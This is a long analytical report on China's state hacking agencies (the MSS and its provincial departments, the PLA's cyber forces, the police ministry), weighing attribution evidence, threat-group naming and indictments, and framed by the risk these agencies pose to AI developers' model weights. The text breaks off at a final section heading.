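# China's State Cyber and Intelligence Apparatus and What It Could Bring Against AI Developers

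## The Chinese agencies that hack, and how outsiders know about them

China's government breaks into foreign computer networks to collect intelligence, watch its critics abroad and prepare for a possible war. Three state bodies do this work. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence and counterintelligence service, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces, and the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police. All three buy tools and services from private companies.

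The Chinese agencies' known victims include defense contractors, universities, law firms and telephone companies. Firms that build the most advanced AI systems may be just as attractive as targets because they hold model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. How worried those firms should be depends partly on what the agencies can do. Most public information about that comes from parties with a stake in the matter, such as American prosecutors, Western intelligence services and security companies that sell protection.

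### The three agencies

The Communist Party controls the agencies through different chains of command. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, the Party's military command, which Xi Jinping chairs. The MSS and the MPS are ministries under the State Council, China's cabinet. *A three-beat waltz* (Chavane, 2024), a study for the security firm Sekoia, adds that the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, oversees the MSS. Police units take orders locally, typically from provincial governments.

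The MSS does most of the hacking of foreign targets, largely through its provincial departments. The US Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* describes the MSS as responsible for domestic counterintelligence, non-military foreign intelligence, and parts of political and domestic security.

The MPS handles crime, public order and terrorism, and it polices what people post online. Its hacking mostly grows out of this work and targets dissidents in China and abroad. In April 2023, for instance, American prosecutors charged 40 MPS officers over a scheme to harass dissidents in the United States through fake social media accounts. The work of the MPS and the MSS overlaps when the target is one of the "Five Poisons", the Party's term for democracy advocates, Taiwan, Tibetans, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement. This is partly because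 the police did some of China's foreign intelligence work before the government created the MSS in 1983. Chavane finds that police intelligence units stayed in place in a few areas, including Shanghai and Guangdong.

The PLA's share is the hardest to judge. In the 2000s and early 2010s, analysts traced most Chinese operations to the PLA, and in 2013 the security firm Mandiant made one of its units famous under the label APT1. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a skilled group that stays in a network for a long time.) The PLA reorganized in 2015 and again in April 2024, when it created a separate Cyberspace Force. After the first reorganization, analysts traced fewer operations to the PLA and more to the MSS, and from 2021 Sekoia linked most Chinese operations to the MSS.

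Chavane offers several explanations. The army may have narrowed its work to wartime targets and left general espionage to the MSS. It may be as busy as before but less visible, either because defense bodies and senior officials seldom disclose break-ins or because its operators are more careful. Or recent campaigns may be too tangled to attribute to a particular unit. Sekoia leans toward the first explanation, without clear evidence for it. Which one is right matters a good deal for any estimate of capacity, because if it is the second or third, the public record leaves out an unknown amount of military hacking.

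In *The hidden network*, a study for the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, Malachiński counts a fourth body, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It regulates telecoms and supports the MSS and the police by helping to supply them with infrastructure and trained people.

### What an intrusion involves, and what capability means

An intrusion usually has five steps. The first is reconnaissance, or learning what machines and people the target has. The hackers Microsoft calls Silk Typhoon, for example, search open websites for leaked data about a target's systems, according to Microsoft's *Silk Typhoon* page. The attackers then get in, perhaps with a stolen password or through a software flaw. A flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed is called a zero-day. The first machine rarely holds what the attackers want, so they move to others, picking up passwords and access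 rights on the way. They then collect the material they came for and, finally, copy it out.

*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a report by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes one such case. Chinese state hackers gained lasting access to an organization's internal network in April 2024. They infected the server that manages its virtual machines with BRICKSTORM, malware that lets them return. They also reached two domain controllers, which check logins across a network, and took cryptographic keys from a server that confirms users' identities to other services. Such keys can let a thief impersonate a legitimate user.

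The steps need not all be planned in advance. The Justice Department alleges that on 19 February 2020 a contract hacker, Xu Zewei, confirmed to an officer of the MSS's Shanghai bureau that he had broken into a Texas university's network. Three days later, the department says, the officer told him which virologists' and immunologists' mailboxes to open.

An actor's capability is what it could do if it chose to. Its intent is what it wants to do, and its priorities determine which targets get its best people and tools. An agency able to steal from an AI company might never try, because a foreign ministry or a missile maker ranks higher. Detected attacks are only partial evidence of capability, intent and priorities, and they can lead analysts to overestimate or underestimate an actor.

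The public count of attacks runs low because detection is slow and incomplete. Google found that the intruders behind one set of BRICKSTORM cases had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average, so a list of known attacks lacks much of the previous year's. Some tools never appear in the record. *China's Covert Capabilities*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research team of an American security firm, describes more than ten patent filings by companies that US prosecutors tie to a well-known hacking group. One covers software for recovering files remotely from Apple computers, which nobody had reported the group doing. The report acknowledges that perhaps nobody ever used the tools in an attack.

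But a long list of victims can make attackers look more skilled than they are. Compromising thousands of mail servers through the same unpatched flaw is evidence of reach, but much weaker evidence of how the same people would fare against a company that expected them.

### Threat group names

Security firms rarely know at first who is behind an intrusion. They group break-ins that seem to share operators, tools or infrastructure, and give each group a name. Each firm uses its own customers' data and its own criteria for grouping, so two firms' names seldom cover exactly the same activity.

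The labels Hafnium, Silk Typhoon and APT27 show how confusing these names can get. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that a group it called Hafnium had been exploiting zero-days in Exchange, its email server software. Microsoft later renamed the group Silk Typhoon. APT27 is a separate, older label. Yet a March 2025 FBI notice, *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks*, lists nine names for the activity of two freelance hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. The nine include APT27, Silk Typhoon and UNC5221, a label that Google uses.

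Others disagree in different ways. The Record, a news site, reported that the indictments of Yin and Zhou treat Silk Typhoon as a subgroup of APT27. Google does not currently consider UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon to be the same group. The security firm Huntress calls APT27, UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon three different operations. In July 2025 the Justice Department released charges against two other men, Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, over the Hafnium campaign. By SentinelLABS' count, this brought the total to four people and three companies behind what had looked like one group. How Yin worked with Xu and Zhang remains unclear.

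Much of the conflict arises because the FBI was labeling people while the firms were labeling behavior. A freelancer can work on several campaigns, and a single campaign can involve people from several employers. The number of group names is therefore an unreliable estimate of the number of Chinese hacking teams, and could be too high or too low.

Loose use of hacking groups' names also distorts the damage figures. An FBI official said in 2026 that the Hafnium campaign compromised more than 12,700 American organizations. But according to SentinelLABS, other state-linked and criminal hackers began exploiting the same flaws on a huge scale at the end of February 2021, and people often blame Hafnium for their attacks. The FBI official's figure may well include some of these other hackers' victims.

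Governments have started to avoid the problem. In August 2025, agencies from thirteen countries published an advisory on the intrusions that security firms call Salt Typhoon. It referred to the hackers only as "APT actors", according to Introvigne's *Who Is Salt Typhoon?*, which draws on research by Natto Thoughts. A year later, officials used the hackers' own name for themselves, QTFY, in an advisory that the American Hospital Association reposted as *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026).

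### The evidence and its gaps

Attribution is the reasoning that links an intrusion to a person, a company or an agency, with a stated level of confidence. It is a matter of degree, as the title of DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* suggests, and it can take years. Microsoft traced the Exchange attacks to Chinese state-sponsored hackers in March 2021. The United States and its partners named the MSS that July. The names of Xu and Zhang, their companies and the Shanghai bureau became public only in 2025.

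The first links normally come from telemetry, the activity data that security products send back from customers' machines, and from whatever investigators recover after a break-in. This evidence is good for linking one intrusion to another but much weaker for identifying who carried them out. At least four Chinese groups have used ShadowPad, a malware platform sold to a small circle of customers, and SC Media's *Chinese APTs have made identity part of the intrusion path* points out that such sharing makes an attack's origin harder to identify. Telemetry also misses some activity because many of the network appliances that hackers using BRICKSTORM favor cannot run standard monitoring software.

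Indictments provide the most detail, because prosecutors can name individuals and quote dated messages between them. But they present only one side's case. In its announcement about Xu, the Justice Department itself describes an indictment as "merely an allegation", and hardly any of these allegations reach court, because most of the accused stay in China. Yin, Zhou and Zhang were all at large when US officials announced or updated their cases. Italian police did arrest Xu in Milan, and he appeared before a federal court in Houston in April 2026, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, called a rare instance. Indictments are also selective. SentinelLABS suspects that the FBI included in the Hafnium charges only what met the legal threshold and withheld other intelligence about the companies.

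Sanctions add less evidence than they seem to. The Treasury can impose them without a trial, and it often acts alongside prosecutors. The Treasury sanctioned two of the defendants in the Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* on the day of the charges. An indictment and a sanctions notice against the same man probably rest on much the same investigation, so counting them as two independent findings would be a mistake.

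Leaked files are valuable because they were not meant for outsiders. The main set, from the contractor i-Soon in February 2024, is excellent evidence about i-Soon. But SentinelLABS places i-Soon in the lowest tier of the state's contractors, and the better ones have not had a similar leak.

Company registries and patent filings are public, and anyone who reads some Chinese can search them. SentinelLABS used them to trace the owners, subsidiaries and products of Shanghai Firetech, the firm where Zhang worked, but found no public tenders or contracts that would identify its customers. The filings for "evidence collection software" would also be consistent with a company that sells forensic tools to the police. SentinelLABS replies that such a company would advertise, and that it found no advertising. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on an absence of evidence.

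Some of the most detailed work comes from Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that publishes research on the people and companies behind Chinese hacking. Readers can check the public records it posts, but not who its members are, where their private material comes from or whose interests they serve. Even so, Malachiński builds on its research, and Chavane cites it on a front company in Hubei province. Both studies also rely on the same few specialists, including Dakota Cary, who works for SentinelLABS' parent company. When reports on this subject agree, it may be because they share sources.

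Intelligence agencies can draw on intercepted messages and human sources that none of these people have, but they publish their conclusions and keep the evidence secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released the US agencies' yearly overview, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, on 18 March 2026. The agencies call China the "most active and persistent" cyber threat to American government, private-sector and critical infrastructure networks. They also judge that China and Russia are still doing research and "pre-positioning", which means gaining access now for an attack later.

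The cyber section of the 2026 edition names no Chinese campaign. The 2025 edition did, and the trade publication MeriTalk quoted its passages on the infrastructure intrusions known as Volt Typhoon and on the compromise of American telecoms. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* counts the omission as significant, and Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, complain that the US assessment hedges on specific ongoing operations. It would be rash to infer that the campaigns had stopped, because the headline judgment on China is almost word for word the same in both years. That similarity also makes the judgment nearly useless for telling whether the threat has grown.

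### Denials and counter-accusations

Chinese officials reject the American account. After the 2025 assessment, Liu Pengyu, spokesman for the embassy in Washington, said the United States had long "hyped up" the China threat as an excuse to maintain its military hegemony, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*. His claim is about American motives and does not answer the individual cases.

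Beijing also accuses the United States of hacking. SentinelLABS says these accusations became organized in July 2021, when the US, Britain and the European Union first jointly condemned Chinese cyber operations, after the Exchange attacks. It says Chinese security companies' reports on American hacking have since been coordinated with Foreign Ministry statements and English-language state media pieces, which it calls propaganda. SentinelLABS is an American company describing a rival government, and Washington also coordinates its announcements. The Justice Department presented its March 2025 charges jointly with the FBI, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, and the State and Treasury departments.

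Outsiders can test some of the material behind the accusations against Beijing. Advisories like the one on QTFY include technical traces that any network's defenders can look for in their own logs, and the indictments give names, companies and dates. The Chinese side's published evidence consists mainly of the security companies' reports. Proof of American hacking would not clear China, since both governments' accusations can be true. A trial of Xu would test the American accusations more directly, because his lawyers could challenge the messages he allegedly exchanged with MSS officers and prosecutors would have to show where they got them.

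## The Ministry of State Security and its provincial departments

The officers who allegedly gave Xu Zewei his orders worked for the MSS's Shanghai bureau, not its headquarters in Beijing. *State security departments* (Joske, 2023), a history of the ministry's provincial branches, found that they carry out most of its foreign intelligence operations and may together have ten times as many staff as the headquarters. When the study came out, governments and security researchers had traced cyberattacks to branches in Sichuan, Guangdong, Hainan, Shandong and Tianjin, but nobody had publicly attributed one to the headquarters.

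### How the departments arose

Before 1983, two civilian bodies did most of China's spying. The Central Investigation Department posted officers to embassies around the world. The police ministry, besides its domestic work, ran double agents inside the Taiwanese and American intelligence services. In July 1983 the government combined most of the Central Investigation Department with parts of the police ministry to form the MSS. Thirteen provincial branches opened in 1983 and 1984. Liaoning province, on the North Korean border, added another, apparently on its own initiative. The last fourteen opened between 1993 and 1995. Most of the branches are called "state security departments", but cities with the rank of a province, such as Shanghai and Tianjin, call theirs bureaus.

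The early departments were largely local creations. At least nine grew out of a provincial arm of the Central Investigation Department, and the police supplied most of the staff (probably as much as 80% in one province). Among the first fourteen departments, every chief whose origins Joske could document came from the region, not Beijing. Some departments also took over police laboratories. One of these laboratories, in Jiangsu, became the MSS's Nanjing Institute of Information Technology, which researches surveillance and cybersecurity.

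Departments tend to work through their region's existing foreign contacts in trade, universities or emigrant communities. One analyst says that Zhejiang's department concentrates on Europe. Shanghai's bureau is known for recruiting current and former foreign officials, and in one case it used the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences as cover. Most of these specialties remain unexplained, according to Joske, and outsiders do not know how Beijing coordinates the departments.

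The provincial departments have probably lost some of their independence. In 2000 the city-level bureaus stopped answering to city governments and came under the provincial departments. The researcher Edward Schwark argues that in 2016 the Party likewise moved the provincial departments from provincial governments to the direct control of the ministry. *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2025) accepts this as likely. If Schwark is right, cases from before 2016, including many of the best-documented ones, may make the departments look freer to act than they are today.

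### The headquarters bureaus

The headquarters has at least twenty numbered operational bureaus. No official chart of them has surfaced, and the six or more that analysts have published over the past two decades contradict each other. Joske and Jeon worked from small details in public Chinese sources. For example, a 2021 social media post by China's top prosecutors' office mentioned that the MSS's 2nd and 13th Bureaus had taken part in a criminal law course. This suggests that both have law enforcement powers, which few MSS bureaus have.

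The ministry reorganized its bureaus in late 2018 or 2019 and changed many of the numbers. Joske and Jeon could say something informed about only seven of the current bureaus. These are the changes that matter most for hacking and technology, along with some neighboring bureaus:

| Bureau | Work until 2018 | Work now |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | Foreign intelligence under official cover | Unknown, but with law enforcement powers |
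| 6th | Science and technology intelligence | Unknown |
| 9th | Surveillance technology, some cybersecurity | Unknown |
| 13th | Technology research, including offensive and defensive cyber work | Counterespionage |
| 14th | Codes and communications | Surveillance technology, security of mail and telecoms |
| 16th | Internal networks, cybersecurity, open-source intelligence | Possibly the security of Chinese interests abroad |

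Before the reorganization, at least three bureaus (the 9th, 13th and 16th) had significant cybersecurity roles. Outsiders do not know how the bureaus divided the work, and Joske and Jeon suspect the division was never very logical. The reorganization gave the ministry a chance to consolidate this work, but Joske and Jeon found no evidence of where it went.

They also think that in the past decade the ministry has created a bureau for data and AI research. The bureau would help the MSS use what it collects through hacking and surveillance and from Chinese technology companies. Their only cited source for the bureau itself is a 2019 job advertisement from an institute in Beijing's Haidian district that belonged to an unnamed national ministry. They argue that this vagueness is typical of a secret agency. This reading is plausible, but it gives little indication of the bureau's size or what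 it has achieved.

### What Beijing supplies

The best-known technical body at the central level is the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, or CNITSEC. It tests the security of technology products, certifies security companies, and runs CNNVD, a national database of software flaws. It was also the public face of the MSS's old 13th Bureau. Many accounts still call CNITSEC the "13th Bureau", but that number passed to the counterespionage bureau in the reorganization. CNITSEC's bureau has a new number that outsiders do not know.

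The Beijing Institute of Electronics Technology and Application (BIETA) is less well known. *BIETA* (Thorne, 2025), a study for the security firm Recorded Future, concludes that the institute is almost certainly affiliated with the MSS, very likely led by it, and likely a front for the ministry's First Research Institute. Recorded Future takes these terms from a US intelligence standard, in which "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%, "very likely" at least 80%, and "likely" at least 55%.

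The evidence that BIETA is affiliated with the MSS is good. BIETA's address is beside or inside the compound that almost certainly houses the MSS headquarters. Thorne identified more than twenty current and former BIETA staff, at least three of whom are almost certainly or very likely MSS personnel. One of them, Wu Shizhong, appears in public profiles as a BIETA researcher. Wu also headed the MSS's Science and Technology Bureau in 2009 and directed CNITSEC from 2005 to 2013.

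The evidence for a link to the First Research Institute is much weaker. It depends largely on You Xingang, who headed BIETA from 2008 to 2023. In 2003, someone of that name won a national prize for young scientists as a researcher at the First Research Institute. Thorne estimates that BIETA's You was then about 39, young enough for the prize, which normally goes to people under 40. The two bodies' work also overlaps. According to a 2007 patent, the First Research Institute had tested a coating that blocks electromagnetic waves, and BIETA has a laboratory in a related field.

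BIETA's main public research interest is steganography, the hiding of information inside ordinary files such as photographs or audio recordings. At least 40 of the 87 academic papers that BIETA staff published between 1991 and 2023 were about it. An intelligence officer could use the technique to exchange messages with a source, and a hacker could use it to get malware past a defender. BIETA also owns a company, CIII, that sells security equipment, tests networks for weaknesses and advertises American and European network-testing software. CIII may not supply everything it advertises, since one American supplier whose products appear on its website told Recorded Future that it does no business in China. Thorne knows of no illegal activity by BIETA or CIII.

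In Thorne's account, the center develops tools and passes them to the provincial departments, whose officers give them to contractors. Two American indictments support parts of this. In a case against officers in Hainan, prosecutors alleged that state security officers had received malware from the MSS to use on foreign victims. In a case about Jiangsu, they alleged that officers had given malware to the people carrying out the intrusions. Thorne also expects that the departments' own specialists write some of their tools. BIETA's role is inferred from its staff and research, so the evidence that Beijing supplies malware is stronger than the evidence that BIETA makes it.

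### Linking departments to hacking groups

Researchers and prosecutors have publicly linked several departments to named threat groups. The evidence varies a lot in quality, and no court has tested any of the five links below.

The link between Hainan and APT40 is one of the strongest. In July 2021 American prosecutors charged three named officers of the Hainan State Security Department and a hacker, alleging that the officers had set up a front company, Hainan Xiandun, to hide the department's role. Intrusion Truth, a group of anonymous researchers, had connected APT40 to the same department in January 2020. Prosecutors may well have read that work, but they can also obtain records that the researchers cannot, so the indictment probably rests partly on independent evidence.

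The evidence linking Hubei to APT31 is similar. In March 2024, prosecutors charged seven men and said the Hubei State Security Department ran APT31 from Wuhan. They named the company Wuhan Xiaoruizhi as one of its fronts. Britain, which had its own victims, sanctioned the company the same day.

The evidence on APT10, a group known for reaching its targets through their IT providers, implicates employees of a Tianjin company but no individual state security officers. In December 2018 prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, who worked for the company, Huaying Haitai. They alleged that the two men acted in association with the Tianjin State Security Bureau, but charged no one from the bureau. A few months earlier, Intrusion Truth had published what it said were Uber receipts showing a suspected APT10 member's trips to the bureau's address.

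The link between Guangdong and APT3 is the weakest of the five. In May 2017 Intrusion Truth traced internet domains that APT3 had used to shareholders of Boyusec, a company in Guangzhou. About a week later Recorded Future pointed out that Boyusec worked with CNITSEC's Guangdong branch. That November prosecutors charged three men connected with Boyusec over intrusions at companies including Siemens, but did not mention the MSS. The public record therefore supports a tie between Boyusec and the MSS, and the Guangdong department is a reasonable guess at which part of the MSS was involved. In 2020 prosecutors accused that department of working with two hackers, but those men had no known connection to APT3.

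According to the Justice Department, Xu Zewei worked for Shanghai Powerock Network while carrying out intrusions for the Shanghai bureau. Prosecutors say he told his co-defendant, Zhang Yu, on 30 January 2021 that he had broken into a second Texas university, this time through Microsoft's Exchange software. On 28 February, they say, he reported his successes to a bureau officer, who told him to get a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer. If that is accurate, the bureau was pooling its hackers' results.

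The pair also allegedly got into the mailboxes of an international law firm and searched for information on particular American policymakers and agencies. Their search terms included "Chinese sources" and "MSS", which a counterintelligence service looking for informants would be expected to use. These terms suggest that the bureau was using the same access for more than one of its missions.

Xu denies the allegations and has said that the police have the wrong man, according to The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US*. A grand jury indicted him in November 2023, and police arrested him in Milan on 3 July 2025 while he was on vacation. In April 2026 an Italian court ruled that the government could extradite him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking* (2026), and he left for Houston on 25 April. China's Foreign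 Ministry criticized Italy for handing him over. His lawyer told TechCrunch that Xu pleaded not guilty to all nine counts, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Xu could face 77 years in prison. Zhang is still free, and the State Department is offering $10 million for information on his whereabouts, Greig (2026) reported on 7 October in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*. That report mentions no trial or verdict for Xu.

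### Jiangsu and the jet engine

The best-documented provincial department is the State Security Department of Jiangsu, a coastal province next to Shanghai. It spent years trying to obtain Western jet engine technology while a Chinese state-owned company was trying to build its own airliner engine. The department used hackers, employees of the target companies and an intelligence officer who approached engineers in person.

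An indictment that American prosecutors released in October 2018 covers the hackers and the employees. It describes intrusions from 2010 to 2015 that centered on a turbofan engine, the type that powers most airliners. A French manufacturer was developing the engine with an American partner. The hackers began in January 2010 with Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine maker in Los Angeles. They took data from the company and later used its website to infect visitors' computers. They then broke into the French manufacturer and American companies that made parts for the engine.

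The French company also had an office in Suzhou, a city in Jiangsu, where the department could reach its staff directly. Prosecutors say the department recruited two of them. One, Tian Xi, allegedly infected a company computer in January 2014 with malware that a department officer had given him. The other, Gu Gen, was the office's head of IT and security. When law enforcement warned the company the next month that it had malware on its systems, Gu allegedly passed the warning to the conspirators, who that same day deleted the internet domain that could have led investigators from the malware back to them.

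The department's third approach relied on Xu Yanjun, a career officer with no known connection to Xu Zewei. He looked for experts at leading aviation companies and arranged for them to visit a Chinese university as guests, with their travel paid and a fee for giving a talk. One of them, an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio, spoke in Nanjing in 2017. After the visit, Xu Yanjun asked him for increasingly sensitive material and eventually for a list of the files on his work laptop. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun in April 2018 after he traveled to Belgium to meet the engineer.

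A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu Yanjun in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets and commit economic espionage, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years. The United States released him in November 2024 in a prisoner exchange. The case against him is much better tested than the allegations in the 2018 indictment, because the hackers and Suzhou employees charged in it have never stood trial.

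Xu Yanjun worked in the Sixth Bureau of the Jiangsu department, as Joske points out, though accounts of the case sometimes place him in the MSS's own Sixth Bureau, which collected scientific and technological intelligence until 2018. Outsiders don't know whether provincial bureaus are numbered the same way as the central ones. The mistake makes a provincial operation look like one run from headquarters. Beijing may have set the goal, since the engine was a national priority, but the public evidence concerns what people in Jiangsu did.

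How much China gained is unclear. Prosecutors allege that the hackers took data, but Xu Yanjun's convictions were for conspiracy and attempts, and the GE engineer gave him nothing of value once the FBI was involved. The operation also hurt the department. Xu had backed up his phone to iCloud, where the FBI found a detailed record of his work and private life. One of the hackers, Zhang Zhang-gui, allegedly gave malware from the department's operations to an outsider, and the two then attacked a San Diego technology company for their own purposes.

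### Whether decentralization helps

Some thirty departments, each with its own contacts and hackers, can make many attempts at once, which might be an advantage. If each attempt on a company has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Local knowledge also helps, as in Suzhou, where Jiangsu's officers found a foreign company's employees in their own province.

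But the calculation only works if the attempts are independent. Departments that receive malware and software flaws from the same center will tend to fail together, because a defender who learns to recognize a tool or fixes a flaw blocks everyone who relies on it. Five similar attempts may then be little more likely to succeed than one. In the Jiangsu case the approaches were quite different, and better filters against malicious email would not have stopped Tian Xi or Xu Yanjun. A single department produced that variety, so the case supports combining hackers with human sources more than it supports having many departments.

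Decentralization can also waste effort. American prosecutors say the Guangdong and Shandong departments both handled the same agent among Chinese dissidents in New York. The departments may have been cooperating, or neither may have wanted to give up a useful source. Contractors add to the waste when they break into whatever they can and look for a buyer afterwards. The Justice Department says much of what they steal is of no interest to the Chinese government.

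Nearly all the officers and contractors in public cases worked for provincial departments, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. The departments run most of the foreign operations, so most of the failures would be theirs even if they were as careful as the ministry's headquarters in Beijing. Public cases are also a poor guide to how much the departments differ in skill, because the most careful departments are the least likely to appear in them.

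China's leaders moved toward more central control in 2000 and probably again in 2016. They may have done so because they saw these costs, but they may just as easily have wanted to stop local politicians from having a secret service at their disposal.

Decentralization probably helps the MSS collect widely from targets with ordinary defenses. Its value is less clear against one very well-defended company, where success may depend on keeping the best people and tools on the same job for a long time. The important unknown is whether Beijing can gather those people and tools from several departments. Joske reproduces a chart from a 1995 state security textbook that shows headquarters units guiding their provincial counterparts, but it is unclear how binding that guidance is or whether a department can refuse to lend its best hackers.

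## The military's cyber forces

The PLA keeps most of its hackers in one organization, the Cyberspace Force, which reports directly to the Central Military Commission, while the MSS spreads its hackers over about thirty departments. In theory, this makes it easier for the military to put its best people on a single target. It is harder to find out what the military's hackers do, and much of the detailed public evidence about them is more than ten years old.

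### The Third Department and Unit 61398

Until the end of 2015, two departments of the PLA's General Staff were mainly responsible for military hacking. *A Disturbance in the Force* (Dahm, 2024) describes how they divided the work. The Third Department collected electronic intelligence and broke into networks to gather information. The Fourth Department handled electronic warfare, such as jamming, and attacks meant to damage or disable networks. The division was awkward because an intruder who can read a power company's files may also be able to shut down its systems.

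The Third Department had twelve numbered bureaus and several research institutes. Most bureaus covered a region or a subject. The Second Bureau in Shanghai, for instance, concentrated on the United States and Canada. China's seven military regions also had technical reconnaissance bureaus, which mostly watched the countries nearest to them.

PLA units use five-digit numbers to conceal their real names, and the Second Bureau was Unit 61398. In 2013 Mandiant identified this unit as the hackers it called APT1. On 19 May 2014 American officials announced charges against five of the unit's officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage* (2014), named them as Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang, Wen Xinyu, Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui. According to the department, these were the first criminal charges for hacking against known state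 actors, and they concerned six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries.

If the charges are true, part of the PLA was gathering information for Chinese businesses, work that had little to do with war. Prosecutors said that Sun took designs for reactor piping from Westinghouse while the company was building four reactors in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. Wen allegedly took cost figures from the solar panel maker SolarWorld and its lawyers' messages about a trade dispute with Chinese manufacturers. The unit had also assigned Huang to build a database of corporate intelligence for a state-owned company, according to the charges.

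After the United States indicted five PLA officers for hacking, China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). None of the officers has stood trial. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* describes the case as part of a wider American effort to establish a norm against hacking for commercial gain.

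### Two reorganizations

China's leaders were already planning to change how the military did this work. In a 2014 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to become a "network powerhouse". Pusztaszeri (2025), in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, treats the speech as the start of a new phase in Chinese policy. In its 2015 military strategy, China promised to speed up development of a cyber force, according to *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight* (2025), by the Washington think tank CSIS.

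In December 2015 Xi created the Strategic Support Force. It combined the Third and Fourth Departments, some of the Second Department's intelligence units, and most of the PLA's space organizations. It took over the military's communications networks a few years later. On 19 April 2024 Xi abolished it and made its parts independent:

| Work | Until the end of 2015 | Under the Strategic Support Force | Since April 2024 |
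|---|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence and cyber espionage | Third Department | Network Systems Department | Cyberspace Force |
| Electronic warfare and cyberattack | Fourth Department | Network Systems Department | Cyberspace Force |
| Satellites and space launches | Mainly the General Armaments Department | Space Systems Department | Aerospace Force |
| Military communications networks | General Staff | Information Communication Base (from 2017–2019) | Information Support Force |

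The PLA did not explain why it gave up on the combined force after eight years. John Costello and Joe McReynolds, in China Brief's *Planned Obsolescence* (2024), think it may have been temporary from the start, a "holding company" where scattered units could mature until they were ready to stand alone. Their main evidence is that the force's operations staff had the same grade, the PLA's measure of an organization's rank, as the cyber and space headquarters it was meant to direct. The force also seems never to have created units at the level where its cyber and space sides would have worked together. The PLA did not fix these problems when it had the chance in 2017, which would make sense if its leaders expected the force to disappear.

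Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, doubts that the Strategic Support Force was meant to be a temporary parent organization that would help its units mature. He notes that the PLA had never before set up a temporary major headquarters, and that Xi's remarks at the founding suggest he wanted this one to last. The logistics units that the PLA also merged in 2016 needed no parent organization to help them mature. Wuthnow thinks the force became a bureaucratic nuisance that did little to coordinate its cyber and space units and made it harder for Xi to see what they were doing. He finds it reasonable to suspect that its leaders failed to pass on important information about the Chinese balloon that the United States shot down in February 2023.

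Corruption may also have played a part. The force's last commander, Ju Qiansheng, disappeared from public view in the summer of 2023 amid rumors of an investigation. Dahm suspects that corruption, infighting and a wish for better performance all contributed. Wuthnow gives corruption less weight, because Ju later reappeared and faced no charges.

Wuthnow's reading is simpler. Costello and McReynolds infer a plan from the force's odd structure, but a clumsy compromise in 2015 could have produced the same structure. They all agree, however, that the cyber units worked largely on their own the whole time, which matters more than the dispute for judging what the PLA can do. The PLA therefore probably lost few of its hackers in the breakup.

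### Why the blame moved to the MSS

Blame for Chinese hacking shifted from the PLA to the MSS after 2015, partly because earlier MSS operations were being publicly identified. Hackers working for the MSS's Jiangsu department were already breaking into aviation companies in 2010, when the PLA was getting most of the attention, but American prosecutors did not charge them until 2018.

There was probably a real change too, and one common explanation is a diplomatic agreement. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. This would have ruled out the kind of work that Unit 61398 allegedly did for state-owned companies, but not spying for military or political purposes.

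The security firm FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, reported in 2016 that successful intrusions by Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Commercial theft also continued after the agreement, and the MSS-linked APT10 hackers allegedly kept stealing from companies into 2018. Beijing may have wanted to move this work from uniformed officers, whom the United States had shown it could identify, to contractors whose links to the state were easier to deny. If so, the 2014 indictment may have mattered more than the agreement.

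The reorganization explains more of the decline than the diplomatic promise does. It moved the Third Department's hackers into a force built to support the PLA in war, where stealing cost data from solar panel makers would be a distraction. It also explains why the change lasted, which a diplomatic promise alone might not. The decline began before the reorganization as well, but military reform was already under discussion, and units may well have slowed down because they expected to lose their headquarters.

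Even so, the PLA went beyond military targets. In February 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of its 54th Research Institute with breaking into Equifax, a credit reporting company, in 2017 and stealing personal data on about 145 million Americans. The theft may have had little to do with helping Chinese companies, since an intelligence service could use such records to find officials with money problems. But it still shows that the PLA was willing to attack a large commercial firm two years after the agreement.

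The last explanation is that PLA hackers became better at hiding. Mandiant had published their unit number and the location of their building, which gave them good reason to change their habits. The US Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), says the PLA has advanced techniques for operating in networks undetected. Military units are also harder for outsiders to trace than contractors, because a soldier working on a base leaves fewer public records than a contractor's company does.

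Better concealment is hard to test as an explanation because it would leave no evidence. Most likely, the reorganization moved much of the commercial theft out of the PLA, and concealment made the military's remaining share look smaller than it is.

### The groups still tied to the PLA

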